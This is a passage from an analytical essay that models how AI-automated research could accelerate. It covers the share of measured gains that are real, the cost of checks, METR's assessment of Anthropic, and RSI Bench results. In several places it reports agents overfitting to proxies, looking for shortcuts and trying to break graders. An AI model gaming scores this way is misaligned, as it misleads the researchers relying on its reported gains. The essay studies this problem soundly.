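Suppose instead that p starts at 1 and falls as the software improves, in proportion to S^(−γ). The growth rate becomes a × S^(λ − β − γ), so growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β + γ.

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, growth accelerates when every gain is real, because the exponent is +0.1. With γ = 0.2, each doubling of the software lowers p by 13%, and the exponent becomes −0.1:

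| Software level | Growth rate if all gains are real | Real share, p | Growth rate with false gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1,024 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 32,768 | 2.83 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

If software initially improves at a rate that would double it in a month, the loop without false gains reaches 1,024 times its starting level after about seven months, and the formula gives infinite growth after 14 months. The loop with false gains takes 14 months to reach 1,024 times its starting level.

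The reverse is also possible. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.55, growth would slow at any constant p. But if p started at 0.5 and rose in proportion to S^0.1, growth would accelerate until the software had improved 1,024-fold. At that point p would reach 1 and could rise no further, so growth would begin to slow.

A falling p might also level off. If p never fell below 0.1 in the example with γ = 0.2, acceleration would resume once the software had improved 100,000-fold. By then, growth would have slowed to about a third of its original pace. False gains can therefore permanently prevent acceleration only if p keeps falling.

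The real share can fall within a single run, as it did in A-Evolve-Training and may have done on kernel tasks. But γ describes what happens as the AI systems themselves improve, and a new generation of systems can start with fresh tests. Comparisons between models are more encouraging because stronger models generally had smaller gaps in *SpecBench* and newer AI checkers missed fewer errors.

Shrinking real gains and the rising cost of confirmation runs could still lower p from one generation to the next. Better judgement and more honest agents would help researchers decide which gains to confirm, but they wouldn't remove either problem.

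### What checking costs

A loop can raise p by spending some of its effort on checks, such as rerunning experiments or reading code. If it spends a share c of its effort this way, the rest produces (1 − c)^λ as much research as before. As a fraction of the error-free rate, at which every measured gain is real and needs no checking,

progress = p × (1 − c)^λ

Suppose spending 30% of the effort on checks raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. With λ = 0.6, the remaining 70% of the effort still produces 81% as much research, because some of the lost effort would have duplicated other work. Progress rises from 0.50 to about 0.73 of the error-free rate (0.9 × 0.81).

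Checks at this level would be worthwhile even if they took up to 62% of the effort. But if a loop already had a p of 0.8, devoting 30% of its effort to checks to reach 0.9 would reduce its progress from 0.80 to 0.73. Reaching 0.9 would be worthwhile only if the checks took no more than 18% of the effort.

These figures assume that effort saved from chasing false gains goes into finding real ones. Suppose a loop has accepted five useful changes and five that do nothing. A final check that deletes the five useless ones raises p from 0.5 to 1, but the software is no better. Checks speed up research when they come early enough to redirect it, as the leaderboard did in A-Evolve-Training.

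Checks also differ in the resources they use. Reading code mostly takes labor, which AI is making cheaper, while a confirmation run on a large model takes compute and time. If compute is scarcer than labor, spending 30% of compute on checks slows research more than spending 30% of labor on them.

### Accepting harmful changes

So far, we have assumed that a false gain wastes effort but doesn't make the software worse. If some accepted changes do harm, p has to include the losses. Suppose a loop accepts ten changes and logs each as a 2% gain. Five really do improve performance by 2% each, three do nothing, and two lower it by 2% each. The net improvement is about 6% instead of 20%, so p is 0.3. If the harmful changes outweighed the useful ones, p would be negative.

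Harm becomes more serious if it doesn't shrink along with the gains. Real improvements get smaller as ideas run out, but a bad change to a training recipe can do as much damage late in a search as early on. The growth rate then becomes

g = p × a × S^(λ − β) − d

where p now covers only gains that are real or empty, and d is the rate of damage. In the slowing example above, suppose growth starts at 10% a month before damage, and damage costs 5% a month. By the time the software has improved 1,024-fold, growth before damage has fallen to 5% and progress stops completely. A constant p could only have slowed it.

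If growth is accelerating and starts out faster than the damage, the same 5% matters less over time. Damage therefore slows a loop most when the loop is already slowing down. It can also be reversed if somebody finds it, as Prime Intellect did in its speedrun recipe. Nobody knows how much damage real loops accept.

### Measured progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring g inside a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use.

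METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the error in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

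When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise only made up for that. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The lower figure would then partly reflect other companies' overfitting to proxies, and 1.9 might be more accurate for Anthropic.

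Faster benchmark progress would not be real acceleration if p had fallen enough to cancel it. p would have to fall by 47%, for example from 0.90 to 0.47, to cancel a 1.9-fold increase, and by 29% to cancel the 1.4-fold increase. If p was low but unchanged, the acceleration would be just as real as if every gain had been genuine, because the same error would affect both periods.

The index can't rule out such a fall. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, where overfitting is easiest, and says the link to broader ability is uncertain. It also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which can hide real progress. Rapid gains on the Remote Labor Index make it unlikely that most recent progress was confined to well-specified tasks, but that index has no comparable record from before 2025, so it can't show whether progress sped up.

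METR's judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. These estimates might be less exposed to benchmark overfitting than the index is, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster.

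After considering all the evidence, most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's public report in August had put AI's effect on its research at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

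### What caused the acceleration

The growth model predicts acceleration because AI does more of the research, so acceleration from other causes would be weaker evidence for the model. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

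A recent addition to the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) suggests another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's pace didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. Both companies may therefore have gained a single speedup from the same training method, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speedup, because coding agents were still too weak.

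Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, driven by reasoning models. The second half is harder to test, partly because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence about causes.

A new training method could raise the pace once and leave it there, while a feedback loop strong enough to outweigh diminishing returns would keep raising it. About a year of data since October 2025 is too little to tell a new steady pace from a gradually rising one, especially if p is changing too. Measurement may not get easier. Later in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in another METR paper, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities AI research depends on are becoming harder to measure.

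### Weak research skills

Agents may also progress slowly because they aren't yet good at research, even when their scores are accurate. In the model, this lowers a instead of p.

In December 2026, the AI data company Scale released a benchmark that tests agents' research skills with less risk of rewarding false gains. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks across ten areas of AI development, including choosing training data, designing models and building evaluators. About 60 AI researchers contributed the tasks. Each agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. It can run a validation script any number of times, but only a hidden test determines its score.

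The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result the agent closes. If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 percentage points, or 71% of the gap. A submission that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score instead of zero. Each model's score on a task is the average of three attempts, which avoids rewarding a single lucky run. Before adding a task, Scale has agents try to break the task's grader and fixes any flaw they find.

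GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 13 models tested, closing 29.7% of the gap on average. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. On pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement has not yet arrived. They found that agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Of these, only looking for shortcuts is clearly a form of proxy overfitting. An agent that stops with compute left over or chooses poor ideas would make little progress even if the score guiding it were perfectly accurate. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had the same two weaknesses.

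Estimating p from the 29.7% figure requires knowing the agents' average gain on the validation script. If that gain were 35%, p would be 0.85, and if it were 59%, p would be about 0.5. The tasks are also small, so a good score doesn't show that an improvement would carry over to a large model.

The 29.7% figure also doesn't mean that agents are 29.7% of the way to automating research, because the best possible score may be unreachable. For example, it might be a loss of zero, which no model can achieve on ordinary text. On that scale, lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.8 would close less than 7% of the gap, although a language-model researcher might consider it a large improvement. The low pre-training scores could partly reflect this scale.

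AI's research skills are improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could soon change.

### Limits of compute

Even excellent AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that fixed computing power limits the number of experiments and that training a new model can take months. They think more efficient software could ease both limits by reducing the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

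Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much limited compute already slows research. Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to more than double in speed, perhaps to 2.5 to 3 times its old rate, for the overall pace to double. Software progress depends on labor and on compute for experiments. If both matter equally, tripling its speed through labor alone takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for uncertainty in the speedup, Cotra estimates that four to nine times as much labor is needed. She raises this to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

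According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. Even without false gains, Cotra's calculation accounts for most of the difference between a 12-fold gain in productivity and a twofold gain in progress.

The same calculation allows a rough comparison between false gains and other causes of slower progress. Because compute is limited and ideas get harder to find, about ten times as much labor yields only twice as much progress, a fivefold loss. False gains would have to lower p to 0.2 to cause an equal loss. A p of 0.5 would only halve progress, but making up for that with labor alone would take four times as much labor, because each false gain also uses up experiments.

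Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026) limits that finding to obvious bottlenecks over the next year in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic redacted the underlying analysis, so the public can't tell whether METR considered a fall in the share of gains that are real as a possible bottleneck.
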